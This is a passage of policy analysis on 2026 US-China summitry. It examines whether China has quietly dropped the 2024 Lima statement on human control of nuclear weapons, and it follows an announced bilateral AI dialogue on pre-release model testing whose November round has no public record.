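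China's habit of repeating its nuclear promises is also evidence against the idea that the Lima sentence was too well established to need repeating. Beijing has restated no first use for decades. In 2022, in 2024 and again in Shenzhen, Xi endorsed the line that a nuclear war cannot be won. When Chinese leaders want other countries to rely on a nuclear promise, they normally repeat it at every opportunity. The known accounts of their three summits with the United States in 2026, and of Shen Jian's speech in Geneva, do not show them repeating the Lima sentence.

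Beijing has not withdrawn the 2024 statement, and Washington may be as responsible as Beijing for its omission at the summits. Trump had little reason to revive Biden's achievement, and Beijing has rarely volunteered statements about its nuclear command. If the Americans did not ask Xi to repeat the statement, his not doing so is weak evidence that Beijing has changed its mind. Bessent's version does not mention nuclear weapons, which suggests that the subject was not the Americans' top priority.

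Chinese commentary on AI after the Shenzhen meeting focused more on competition. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seemed to want both countries to manage the risks while the US kept its technological lead. He had recent evidence. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including through data centres abroad.

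### The talks due in November

The September agreement called for another round of the AI dialogue by November. On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported his speech as the launch of the talks, but a week later EconoTimes still described the talks as upcoming.

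There appears to be no public report that the round took place. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, and their officials may have met there without announcing it. Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions communication and coordination on AI but no dialogue, although its September account did refer to one. By then the two governments had announced or promoted the dialogue in May, September and November without publishing an agenda, a list of participants or a result. Reuters expected Trump and Xi to meet for a fourth time in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
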